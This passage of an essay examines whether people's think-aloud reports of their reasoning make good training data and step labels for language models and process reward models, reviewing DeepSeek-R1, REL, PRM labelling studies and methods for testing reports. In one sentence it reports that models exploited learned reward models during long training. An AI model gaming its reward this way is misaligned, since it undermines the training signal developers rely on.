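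Someone might object that a model doesn't think like a person, so people's real thinking is irrelevant to training it. If a woman multiplies 36 by 24 and accurately reports how she carried the 2, training a model on her report won't make it carry the 2 as she did. This is a good reason not to require that labels for arithmetic be true of the person who gave them.

But a model learns to produce text like the text it was trained on, so traces that leave out failed attempts give it few examples of anyone abandoning a failed approach. Invented reasons can do similar damage. Labelers might say they rejected steps for unclear notation when the wrong final answer had made them suspicious. A PRM that writes a critique before each score would then learn to criticize notation, and might mark down good steps for it.

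This reply shows that omissions and inventions in people's reports affect what a model learns, but not that the remedy has to be a more truthful report. An editor could improve the data by adding a false start that no solver made, or by replacing the complaint about notation with a real flaw in the step. Whether a report is true becomes important when the editor doesn't know what is missing. A computer can list the dead ends in the Game of 24, and a teacher can fill in the count of fives in 20!, but nobody has a comparable account of how a mathematician decides which problem is worth a year's work, or how a doctor senses that a patient is sicker than the tests suggest.

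## Do models learn more from people's reasoning than from other sources?

On math problems with checkable answers, the most successful training has relied more on models' own graded attempts than on solutions that people wrote. But people usually write solutions for a reader, so this is weak evidence about think-aloud transcripts. Researchers have hardly tried training models on those transcripts.

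### Learning from final answers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without first showing it worked examples. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. Fixed rules checked whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning appeared in the required place, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. Training then made an attempt more or less probable according to how its reward r compared with the others in its group:

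advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so a bad step in an attempt that happens to reach the right answer is reinforced as much as the good steps. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

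R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning traces grew longer and began to include checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches.

Guo and colleagues write that relying on human-annotated traces "hinders scalability and introduces cognitive biases". They also argue that imitation limits a model to the level of its examples and keeps it from finding better, non-human ways to reason, and that the answers people write often leave out reflection and checking. The last objection applies to solutions written for readers, but it is almost an argument for think-aloud transcripts, where people do hesitate and check. The limit on imitation could apply to both. However, Guo and colleagues offer only a hypothesis that human patterns limit exploration, and R1-Zero's success doesn't show how far a model trained on transcripts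 would get.

DeepSeek collected no human reasoning for this training, but R1-Zero had already learned from a great deal of human writing. Its base model was trained on web pages and e-books containing so much mathematics and code that, according to Guo and colleagues, it had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces. They believe this is why it could produce plausible attempts that reinforcement learning could then select from. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

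R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek started again with thousands of example traces for the released model, R1. Guo and colleagues describe these examples as showing a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process". That describes how the traces read, so we can't tell from it whose thinking they record. The table shows three of the scores at each stage.

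| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% |
| R1 Dev1 | Example traces | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| R1 Dev3 | Further examples, including other kinds of task | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| R1 | Dev3 plus more reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% |

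Dev1 did much worse at mathematics than R1-Zero, but it hadn't yet had any reinforcement learning, so the gap doesn't show that the example traces were harmful. The base model started at 15.6% on AIME, and the examples seem to have taken it about two-thirds of the way to R1-Zero's score. The final model, R1, scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, which is little more than half a problem, and 9.3 points lower on the Chinese olympiad. Its clearest gain over R1-Zero was in following instructions.

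DeepSeek also decided against process reward models for these tasks, because it had seen models exploit learned reward models of both kinds during long training. For tasks such as writing, where no rule could check the answer and there was no reliable reward, Guo and colleagues used human annotation to create examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

### What OpenAI said about human examples

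OpenAI had described a similar approach a few months earlier, when it released its reasoning model o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to think productively in a "highly data-efficient" process. In a talk three weeks later, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI researcher Giambattista Parascandolo said long thought processes are hard to find because people don't write down their inner monologue. The solution was to have the model develop its own way of reasoning.

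Parascandolo's complaint is that people rarely write down their inner monologue. A company could still pay them to speak it, and the complaint doesn't imply that the recordings would be bad training data.

OpenAI reportedly also made a stronger claim. In two videos from the days after the release, *ChatGPT o1* and *o1*, a commentator said that OpenAI had not trained the model on human-annotated reasoning steps and had found model-generated chains of thought better than human examples. The commentator added that human examples work but don't scale very well. This would be important evidence from a leading lab, but the commentator gave no figures and didn't say whether the human examples were polished solutions or closer to thinking aloud.

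### Imitating people and imitating models

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), researchers tried to turn a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, into a reasoning model through examples alone. They used traces from an existing reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, as one source of examples. They also tried carefully designed human-written solutions, which they refined over several rounds, but these solutions failed to make the model reason in the long, exploratory way they wanted.

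The researchers also had language models insert self-checks and reflection into ordinary solutions, but the resulting traces stayed shallow. So the human solutions probably didn't fail just because they lacked phrases such as "let me check that". One possible explanation is that QwQ comes from the same family as the base model, so its traces may have been closer to text the base model could already produce. The human writers also composed their solutions for training rather than reporting their thoughts as they had them, so the study didn't test think-aloud data.

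Copying a stronger model's reasoning traces is now a common alternative to collecting human ones. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) describes training on thousands of these model-generated traces as an often critical step before reinforcement learning, even for larger models. This training can introduce kinds of reasoning that the student model wouldn't develop through reinforcement learning alone. However, a lab with the strongest model has no stronger one to copy.

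Model traces are no more certain to be sound than human ones. Developers often keep the traces that reach the right answer, which is the same shortcut as labeling every step good when a solver succeeds. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test directly whether such traces are valid, because no program can mechanically check reasoning in ordinary language.

### A small trial that began with speech

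In *REL*, Simonds, Lau and Bandi (2024) came closest to training a model on think-aloud data. They recorded a solver talking through old AIME problems and transcribed the speech with software. In one transcript, the speaker misreads a row of lily pads as having only three, corrects the mistake, and then wonders whether there is a simpler method than their first idea.

The researchers turned the recordings into 100 worked solutions and used them to train GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. For comparison, they trained the same model on 1,000 official solutions. They tested each version three times on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

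| Training examples | Accuracy | Right answers in 90 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.66% | 6 |
| 1,000 official solutions | 5.56% | 5 |
| 100 worked solutions that began as speech | 18.89% | 17 |

This is a large difference for so few examples, though the 90 attempts cover only 30 different problems. The worked solutions also raised the larger GPT-4o's score from 12.0% to 22.22%.

But the model learned from a rewritten version of what the solver had said. Someone tidied the transcript by hand, then GPT-4o mini and o1-mini expanded it, following instructions to add brainstorming, reflection and checks. If the solver had got the problem wrong, the language model kept the flawed reasoning, added a line such as "Ah, I see I've made a mistake here", and continued with reasoning from the official solution. The transcript then appeared to show the solver catching an error they had missed. Human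 editors joined the pieces and added more substantial checks.

These traces were therefore unreliable records of the solver's thinking, but they still worked as training data. Simonds and colleagues made some of the changes because, in early tests, leaving human algebra mistakes in the data made models introduce errors into calculations they had previously got right. So a faithful transcript may be worse training data than a corrected one, at least if nobody marks the mistakes.

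The human recordings still seem to have contributed something. Simonds and colleagues say that language models prompted without a human starting point couldn't produce convincing exploration. They also observed that trained models tried strategies such as solving a simpler case first only if the human examples included them. These observations are informal, and Simonds was the annotator, so the strategies may reflect one person's habits.

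The gain could also have had other causes. o1-mini was a reasoning model, so its additions may have passed on some of its own reasoning habits. The trained GPT-4o mini also wrote much longer solutions, averaging 2,152 tokens against 826 before training, which gave it more room to reason. To separate these causes, the researchers could have trained one copy of GPT-4o mini on official solutions expanded by the same models in the same way, and another on the raw transcripts.

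No later experiment appears to have made that comparison. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) is about models that talk while they reason, not people. A decisive experiment would control for length and train copies of one model, each on one of four sources for the same problems: raw think-aloud transcripts, edited transcripts, solutions that the same people wrote for readers, and a model's traces. Until someone does this, the claim that real human thinking is better training data than a good imitation remains untested. The answer may also have changed since 2024, because current models already write long, exploratory traces without a human example to start them off.

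### How to label steps without people

Process reward models need labels on steps, and here too machines have taken over much of the work. A common method is to sample continuations. A language model starts from a given step and finishes the solution several times, and software counts how often it succeeds:

step score = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) describes this as the method behind Math-Shepherd, an early PRM trained on automatically generated labels. For example, if six of eight continuations from "six eights, forty-eight" reach 24, the step scores 0.75. Mira's opening move, 8 - 5 = 3, should score 0, so sampling can identify it as a dead end without asking her.

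The score also depends on the model that writes the continuations, though. Suppose a step is sound but the rest of the problem is hard, so the model succeeds only 20% of the time. All eight continuations will fail about one time in six (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), giving the sound step a score of zero. A stronger model might start again after the dead end 8 - 5 = 3 and reach 24 every time, which would give that step a perfect score.

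*Athena* (2025) reports that when a reasoning model wrote the continuations, more than 98% of steps were labeled correct, apparently because the model usually recovered from mistakes. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 completions. *R-PRM* (2025) states that the method inevitably introduces bias and noise.

Another approach is to have a language model judge each step. This doesn't penalise a sound step for leading to a hard problem, but the judge can make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team found that PRMs trained on sampled continuations typically did worse than those trained on labels from humans or a model judge. They then combined sampling with a judge, though they still regard human annotation as a source of high-quality labels.

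Formal checkers are the strictest option. In a proof language such as Lean, a program accepts a step only if it follows from the rules, so labeling it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a person or model first has to write the reasoning in that language. Formal checkers also don't measure whether a valid step is a good idea, and they can't be applied to Mira's feeling about big numbers.

In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), researchers trained ThinkPRM, which writes out its check of each step before giving a verdict, on roughly 8,000 human labels, only 1% of those in PRM800K. Outside mathematics, it beat verifiers trained on the full set by 8% on graduate-level science questions and 4.5% on programming problems. A PRM from Zhang and colleagues, trained on far more machine-made labels, also struggled on the programming problems.

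The comparison weakens the case for collecting human labels in bulk, and it may also reduce the need for human-written reasons, since ThinkPRM writes its own. But it doesn't show that the other 99% of the human labels are useless. ThinkPRM started from models that could already reason at length, while the older kind of verifier gives a score without writing anything first, so much of the gain may come from the model's ability to work through a step.

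People are still useful for testing the models that check reasoning. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), the benchmark PRMBench uses errors that a language model introduced and human annotators verified. Like the labelers of PRM800K, these annotators judge whether reasoning is sound. None of these comparisons tests labels taken from people's reports of their own reasoning.

### Predicting choices from speech

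Think-aloud data has a clearer advantage for predicting what people will do. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* (2025) analysed 44,038 transcripts of people thinking aloud about risky choices, each paired with what the person chose. Language models that used the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic psychological models and neural networks did. They also needed only a few examples to make predictions about new individuals.

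Someone choosing between two bets might say, "I want the better odds, so I'll take the second one." A language model can predict this choice by reading the end of the sentence. If it sees only "I want the better odds", it has to work out which bet has better odds, so a correct prediction would be better evidence that the reason mattered. The study's abstract does not mention removing people's stated choices, so the result may partly reflect how often people stated them.

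Cutting each transcript before the speaker names a choice would help, but the remaining text could still hint at it. A stricter test would use what someone said about one set of bets to predict their choices on others. If a model given the transcripts predicted those choices better than a model given only the person's earlier choices, the transcripts would contain information about how the person decides.

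Accurate predictions would also be about people who are speaking, and they might choose differently in silence, as Russo's students did on gambles.

The study also found that the transcripts led language models to reason more like people. This is useful for simulating people, but it doesn't necessarily make the models' reasoning better. A model that learns someone's dislike of risk might predict that person's choices well but also choose the bet with the lower expected payoff.

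### How people's traces differ from models'

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared what people say with what models write when they reason. The first version had only 54 human traces. According to The Decoder's report on that version, people abstracted more and switched more flexibly between ways of representing a problem, while models produced long, repetitive chains of reasoning.

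A later version compared 1,346 think-aloud traces from people recruited online with 450 traces from 15 models, all on the same 30 problems, which included story problems, everyday diagnoses and open-ended cases. GPT-4.1 searched each trace for 28 features of reasoning, such as checking a step or setting a goal. After adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 were more common in the models' traces, including abstraction and restructuring problems. Only two features, awareness of one's situation and awareness of one's own abilities, were more common in people's traces.

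The larger comparison reverses part of the earlier findings. It may still underestimate how much models can learn from people's reasoning because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, people leave out practised steps when they speak.

Right and wrong answers also left different marks. The table gives average scores from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), adjusted for length.

| Feature | People, right answer | People, wrong answer | Models, right answer | Models, wrong answer |
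|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Going back to an earlier step | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

People who got a problem wrong often became incoherent, but models that got it wrong stayed coherent. A PRM that learned from human transcripts to treat coherence as a sign of good reasoning might therefore score models' failed reasoning too highly. The last row also shows that models that answered correctly went back to earlier steps more often than people did, at least on these problems, which weakens the argument that people's transcripts would supply dead ends missing from other data.

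People's reasoning may be more useful on problems without a definite answer. Their traces contained slightly more goal-setting and self-assessment on open-ended cases than on story problems, while models' traces contained less of both. But it is doubtful which open-ended answers were right, because GPT-4.1 graded them against a response written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The participants were also not experts, so their traces can't show how a good doctor or mathematician handles uncertainty.

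Models are poor at writing think-aloud transcripts. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks from ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems. They asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. When one student had said only "Two atoms", the model produced a step-by-step reconstruction of the whole problem. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed more smoothly from what came before, and these differences grew when the model had more information about the problem.

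GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. With the fuller information, it predicted an average 83% chance that they would get the next step right, but they did so about 36% of the time. It could barely distinguish the steps they would get right from those they would get wrong. A tutoring program trained on such imitations might withdraw help too early.

The prompts were deliberately simple, so better ones might have produced more convincing novices. Borchers and colleagues think imitating novices faithfully will probably require training on real think-aloud data, which they did not try.

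## How can reports be collected and tested before they become labels?

People can judge whether a step is sound long after the solver has finished, but evidence of whether the solver took that step depends on what researchers record during the work. Researchers therefore have to make most of the important decisions before they collect any reports.

### Collecting the report

Solvers need problems that they can't answer by routine, in a setting where they can speak freely. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, describe how de Groot studied expert chess players by giving them positions from unfamiliar games and asking them to choose a move while thinking aloud. In a real match, thinking aloud would have revealed their plans to their opponents. Researchers have similarly given doctors written cases to diagnose, since hearing every possible diagnosis could frighten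 a patient.

Solvers should practise thinking aloud before they start the real problems. Ericsson and Simon warn that people, especially students, are used to explaining their thoughts to someone else, so they recommend simple warm-up tasks. One is multiplying 24 by 36 mentally, where a good report is a string of fragments like "carry the 2". *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) used four warm-up tasks: multiplying 11 by 12, counting the windows in a friend's home, naming 20 animals, and taking a pen apart and putting it back together. Counting windows is useful practice because most people have to picture the house and put the picture into words.

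People should practice until they can report properly, not just until they can do the task. Wurgaft and colleagues repeated each of two practice puzzles until the player solved it. This ensured that everyone could play the Game of 24, but not that they could think aloud. In *A Web-Based Interactive Tool to Reduce Childhood Obesity Risk*, a study of how easily children could use a website, a moderator had each child think aloud while turning up a tablet's volume, and repeated this until the child understood. Russo and colleagues spent the whole first session on training, with a number puzzle that they didn't use again.

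The instruction should ask solvers to say whatever goes through their minds, and it should not mention reasons, methods or clarity. According to Ericsson and Simon, people who have to explain themselves tend to adopt more orderly and rigorous strategies because these are easier to communicate. The project should also keep the exact wording of the instruction with the data. In *think aloud protocol can influence results of usability testing*, Murphy and Olmsted-Hawala (2013) advise website testers to document which kind of think-aloud they used. Without the wording, someone who later finds "because" in a transcript can't tell whether the solver was already thinking of a reason or was answering a request for one.

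If a solver goes quiet, a neutral reminder such as "keep talking" is enough, and reminders should be rare. Wurgaft and colleagues used automatic reminders and also asked players after each puzzle to rate how fully they were voicing their thoughts. They asked anyone who answered 3 or less out of 5 to say more. Many recordings still contained nothing relevant, so frequent reminders don't reliably produce relevant reports.

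Reminders may also do harm. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people break four-digit codes, in a game like Mastermind, while a small matching task interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds in most conditions. The effect of thinking aloud on success and speed depended on whether there were interruptions and on whether a sound, a visual signal or both announced them. People thinking aloud also took longer to respond to the interruptions. This evidence is indirect, because a reminder is less disruptive than a second task. Russo and colleagues sensibly rank the possible harms: changing the reasoning is unacceptable, leaving thoughts out is less serious, and slowing people down usually doesn't matter. By that ranking, a gap in the transcript is better than a reminder that changes what the solver does next.

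Software should record and timestamp every action while the solver works. Once the solver finishes, they can watch a replay and report what they remember thinking at each point. They should see the replay instead of the original problem, because Russo's students probably redid some of their sums when they saw the problem again. The replay will still reveal part of the problem, so the project should mark anything that appears only in this second report as recalled. It should also collect second reports on only some of the problems, because expecting to report changed how accurately Russo's students worked. Comparing accuracy on problems with and without second reports would give some idea of whether this was happening.

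Finally, someone else should judge whether the steps are sound, without knowing who the solver was.

### Keeping the transcript apart from the trace

Raw speech makes a poor reasoning trace. The person multiplying 36 by 24 said "144 plus 72", and an editor would have to change the 72 to 720 for a reader to follow the step. But if the project saves only the edited line, nobody can later tell which parts came from the speaker and which from the editor.

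A project can avoid this by storing the recording, a word-for-word transcript and the edited trace separately. Each line of the trace should either link to the moment in the recording it came from or be marked as an editor's addition. For Mira's game, "8 - 5 = 3" would link to her first few words. A line such as "This leaves 3, 3 and 6, which cannot make 24" would be marked as an addition, because she never said it.

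Using a language model to edit transcripts is risky. The model could make a transcript longer and smoother, like those of the simulated students in the study by Borchers and colleagues, and turn two muttered words into a complete argument. The added steps may make the trace better for training, as seemed to happen when Simonds and colleagues expanded their recordings, but they are not evidence of how the solver reasoned.

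A transcript can contain words that nobody spoke. Wurgaft and colleagues transcribed their recordings with OpenAI's Whisper, which commonly produces phrases such as "Thank you" when the audio is silent, and they filtered out such transcripts. If a dataset doesn't include the audio, later users can't check whether anyone spoke the transcribed words.

### Turning speech into steps

The next job is to divide the transcript into steps. Wurgaft and colleagues treated each game as a search and had a language model turn it into a graph. Each point in the graph is the set of numbers available to the player, and each line is an operation that leads from one set to another.

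Mira starts at {3, 5, 6, 8}. "Eight minus five, three" takes her to {3, 3, 6}, "three times six, eighteen" to {3, 18}, and "plus the other three, twenty-one" to {21}. She then returns to the start and goes through {3, 5, 48} and {2, 48} to reach {24}. A subgoal, such as trying to make 12 first, becomes a line that runs backwards from 24. The graph also records the order in which the player tried things, including her dead end at {21}.

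The model wrote a short program to build the graph instead of drawing it directly. The researchers had written ten examples to guide it. Software then checked the program for mistakes, such as a wrong result or a number that wasn't available, and sent faulty programs back for correction up to five times.

To test the method, two of the researchers coded 50 randomly chosen games by hand. They measured disagreement as the number of changes needed to turn one coder's graph into another's, adjusted for graph size. The two researchers' graphs were closer to each other than to those of any of the seven language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the three models that came closest, and it made the fewest detectable errors, so the researchers used its graphs.

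Coding 50 games took the researchers an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes, or about ten minutes a game. At that rate, all 4,947 usable games would have taken 816 hours. Claude coded them in under two hours for $74, about one and a half cents each. Newer models' codes may well match people's more closely, but a project would still need to code a sample by hand to check, because agreement could differ on another task.

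Two features of this method would need to change before the graphs could be used as step labels. The software's check for wrong results is meant to catch the model's mistakes, but it could also flag mistakes the player made. If Mira had said "three times six, sixteen", the model might have corrected it to 18, and the dataset would have lost a real example of a bad step. The prompt also gave the model the player's submitted answer and the time taken. This helps the model interpret unclear speech, but it could lead the model to include steps that appear in the answer but not in the recording.

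Some thoughts don't fit the graph. Wurgaft and colleagues give the example "There has to be some multiplication here", which is neither an operation nor a subgoal in their scheme. A project that studies how people choose what to try should keep a category for remarks like this.

### Who drops out

Wurgaft and colleagues recorded 6,400 games and removed 1,240 because the speech contained nothing relevant to the task. They then removed another 174 games from players who had at least half of their games excluded for this reason. Together with a few other exclusions, this removed all the games of 99 of the 640 players.

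It was reasonable to remove these games, since a silent recording contains no reported steps. But the remaining players talk readily while doing arithmetic, and they may not solve problems like everyone else. Someone who looks at the numbers until a pattern stands out has less to say than someone who tries one sum after another. If quiet players are more likely to work by looking, the dataset will overstate how common step-by-step search is. Ericsson and Simon's theory also predicts short reports on the easiest and hardest problems, so the missing games may include many in which the player saw the answer at once and many in which the player got stuck.

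Li and colleagues lost far less data, excluding 19 of 1,365 think-aloud transcripts (1.4%). However, they removed only transcripts that had three words or fewer or weren't in English, so a transcript with ten irrelevant words would have stayed in. Their puzzles were written problems about stories and everyday situations, which may also be easier to talk through than arithmetic.

A project can't recover the missing speech, but it can check how silent games differ from the others, because the software still has their answers, times and button presses. If silent games are much faster or end in different solutions, anyone using the transcripts should know that they underrepresent those games. The accuracy comparison between speakers and silent controls should include every game, whether or not the player spoke, since scoring an answer doesn't require a transcript.

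### Testing for reactivity with a silent group

To test whether reporting changes the reasoning, a project should randomly assign people to two groups, give both the same problems, and ask only one group to think aloud. It should then compare the groups' accuracy, time and, where a problem has several solutions, which ones people find. Fox and colleagues found almost no average effect of thinking aloud, but Russo's results on gambles and addition show why each new task needs its own check.

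These checks need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 53% to 49%, the difference in the Game of 24 study, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs about this many trials:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.53 × 0.47 + 0.49 × 0.51) / 0.04² ≈ 2,400

That is 240 people per group at ten puzzles each. The Game of 24 study had 600 control trials and at most 960 trials from speakers given the same puzzles. By the same method, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a four-point fall in accuracy, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none.

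The formula assumes independent trials. Ten trials from one person aren't independent, because some people are better at the game, so a project may need more trials than the formula gives. Comparing people on identical puzzles reduces the number needed, since it removes some of the variation. A project should also decide in advance how large a change it can tolerate. Detecting a ten-point fall takes only about 400 trials per group, which may be enough if a smaller change wouldn't matter.

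### Comparing reports with an independent record

A silent group can't show whether a concurrent report is accurate. Russo and colleagues say that testing accuracy is nearly impossible without a second source of evidence from the same moment. The main candidates are actions, eye movements and timing.

The project team should decide what to look for before seeing the reports. Ericsson and Simon recommend a task analysis, which lists the sequences of thoughts that could lead someone to a solution. Siegler and Stern, for example, could question children's reports on 18 + 7 − 7 because they knew the shortcut, answering 18 without calculating, would be much faster than the full calculation.

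The record is an independent check on the speech only if whoever codes the speech can't see the record. In the Game of 24 study, the model was given each player's final answer, so a match between its graph and that answer would be poor evidence that the player had reported those steps. A project could instead have one coder work from the speech alone and another from the button presses, then compare their results.

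Researchers should also test the coding on cases where they know the answer. In one of the two experiments in *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols*, the researchers told people how to choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Language models then rated whether the transcripts showed people judging each option as a whole or comparing the options feature by feature, and the ratings reflected the shift in strategy that the instructions caused. This supports the coding, but people may repeat aloud an instruction they have just heard, so the result is weaker evidence that the coding works for strategies people choose themselves.

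Morris and colleagues took a similar precaution with their record of how people chose homes and films. They created artificial choosers with known preferences and methods, and confirmed that their mathematical models could identify both. If the models had failed this test, a mismatch with someone's report could have come from errors in the models.

Researchers can also introduce an influence deliberately and see whether people report it. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* gives the example of familiarity: people tend to like things more when they have seen them before, but typically don't mention this as a reason. For step labels, researchers could show some labelers the same notation many times before they judge steps that use it. If those labelers became more lenient and attributed their leniency to the mathematics, their reasons would omit the effect of familiarity.

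All of these records have gaps. Button presses show what Mira entered, but not the sums she did mentally and abandoned. A record can therefore confirm some steps and contradict others, but leave many unchecked. The dataset should mark those steps as unchecked and not count them as accurate.

### Predicting what people do next

If a report describes how someone really decides, it should help predict what they do next. That prediction should be compared with one based on their earlier answers alone. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* showed that transcripts help predict the choices they accompany, but a speaker may announce the choice in the transcript. Two newer studies avoid this problem by predicting choices on other trials.

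In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) had 86 people choose between lotteries in 20 problems and write a short explanation after each choice. A language model searched the explanations for 47 possible reasons, such as preferring the lottery with the better worst outcome. About 95% of the time, the reasons it found favored the option the person had chosen. This shows that the model interpreted the explanations correctly, but not that the explanations were accurate, because someone who invents a reason will normally invent one that fits their choice.

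The researchers then used the reasons people gave on some trials to predict choices on others. For comparison, they also made predictions from every reason consistent with people's past choices, whether or not anyone had mentioned it. Predictions from the stated reasons were 0 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate and relied on fewer reasons (effectively about 25, compared with 40).

The 3.5-point advantage came when the researchers used each person's own past reasons, but those predictions were right 65.1% of the time, no better than predictions using the whole group's reasons. Using the reasons people gave for the same problem raised accuracy to 76.3%, but there the explanations had no advantage over choices alone. The explanations therefore seem to help identify which reasons matter to people in general, but they provide little evidence that one person's account captures how that person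 decides differently from others.

In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested individuals more directly. A language model wrote formulas to describe how each of 72 people chose between gambles, using either the person's choices alone or the choices and a transcript of what the person had said aloud. The researchers scored the formulas on ten choices the model hadn't seen. The formulas written with transcripts fitted those choices better for 43 of the 72 people, and the average improvement was statistically significant.

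For 69.4% of the people, adding speech also changed the kind of formula that came out best. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that speech reveals mechanisms that choices alone cannot. They may be right, but different formulas can fit ten choices about equally well, so some of the changes could be due to chance. The researchers also used those ten choices to select the best formulas, both with and without speech. This needn't favour either, but a stricter test would keep some further choices aside until the end.

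For mathematical reasoning, a project could run a similar test with a player who says, "I always look for factors of 24." If her report is accurate, it should help predict whether she starts the next puzzle by multiplying, beyond what her earlier moves suggest. The report could still be true if the prediction fails, since a player can have a good reason for one move that never applies again. Even if the prediction succeeds, some steps in her transcript may not have happened. This test is best for reports of general methods and preferences, while comparing reports with an action log is better for individual steps.

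### Asking people to judge their own explanations again

An easier check is to show people their explanations later and ask whether they still accept them. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could give a pair more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label.

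At least a month after finishing, the same annotators saw all 1,933 explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. They approved 88.6% of their own explanations, and at least two of the other three annotators approved 82.8%. This second round took each person about 15 hours, or 28 seconds per explanation, so it is a fairly quick way to find mistakes.

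Checking did find some obvious mistakes. One annotator had explained a label for a passage about Jesuits by saying that "the speaker does not understand", though the passage has no speaker. Everyone rejected this explanation, including the person who wrote it. People were worse at catching their own doubtful uses of the label "left open". Of the 153 explanations for that label that were rejected by their writer or by the other annotators, 92 were rejected only by the other annotators.

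*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these judgments and found a similar weakness. Judged against the group's consensus, labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of being wrong compared with labels on other items. Part of this difference is built in, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items. But annotators judged their own work more leniently on ambiguous items, where the odds that they would reject a label were about a third lower.

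This favours a separate judge, though one judge isn't enough. In the analysis by Chew and colleagues, approval depended much more on who judged the explanation than on who wrote it. They estimated that a typical judge would approve about 91% of explanations on an average item, compared with about 76% for a fairly strict judge and 97% for a fairly lenient one. These figures are rough because there were only four judges. A project could measure and correct for differences in strictness by having several judges rate some of the same steps.

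Neither kind of judging can detect a sensible explanation that the annotator made up after choosing the label, because the judges were asked whether the explanation makes sense, and an invented one often does. Mira would probably still approve "I saw I had to halve 48" a month later, and so would her peers. Rejection doesn't show that an explanation was invented, either. One annotator had called a statement about newspaper inserts costing $5 false because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". The same annotator later rejected this explanation, though two of the other three accepted it. The annotator may well have thought that at the time and then changed their mind.

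### How many steps to check

Suppose Mira plays another game, with 4, 7, 8 and 8, and we know her every step. She first tries 8 + 8 = 16, 16 + 7 = 23 and 23 + 4 = 27. She then tries 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 − 8 = 20. Next she tries 8 × 4 = 32 and 32 − 8 = 24, which doesn't count because it doesn't use the 7. Finally she finds 8 / 8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24.

Her report gives seven of these ten steps. It leaves out 23 + 4, 28 − 8 and 32 − 8, the points at which each attempt failed. It also adds a step that never happened: "I divided 24 by 4, so I knew I needed a 6." Two standard measures describe the result:

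precision = real steps reported / all steps reported = 7/8

recall = real steps reported / all real steps = 7/10

Fabricated steps lower precision, and omitted steps lower recall. A judge of soundness would accept the invented step because working back from 24 to 6 is a good idea.

Even with a precision of 7/8, most reports can contain an invented step. If every reported step independently had a 1/8 chance of being invented, only (7/8)⁸, or about 34%, of eight-step reports would have no invented steps. This figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If one person in eight invented every step and the rest invented none, precision would still be 7/8, but 87.5% of reports would have no invented steps.

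To estimate the rate of invention to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a project would need to check about this many steps:

n = 1.96² × (1/8) × (7/8) / 0.05² ≈ 170

This again assumes that the steps are independent and chosen at random from the dataset. But steps from the same report tend to be alike, because a person who invents one may invent others. If the correlation between steps in the same eight-step report were 0.2, the project would need about 400 steps, from roughly 50 reports.

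The calculation also assumes that the check is always right. If it wrongly flagged 5% of real steps as invented, a true rate of 12.5% would look like about 17%, and checking more steps would not fix the error. The check can also cover only steps that leave a trace. A record of button presses could not show whether Mira divided 24 by 4, as she claimed, so a project that checked only her arithmetic would miss the one step she made up.

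### Matching the report to the task

Few projects need every test. Testing whether reports match people's actual reasoning becomes worth the effort when a dataset is supposed to show how people search, decide or judge.

| Task | Report worth collecting | Test it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Derivations that others can check, such as algebra | A clear written solution | A soundness check by another person or a program |
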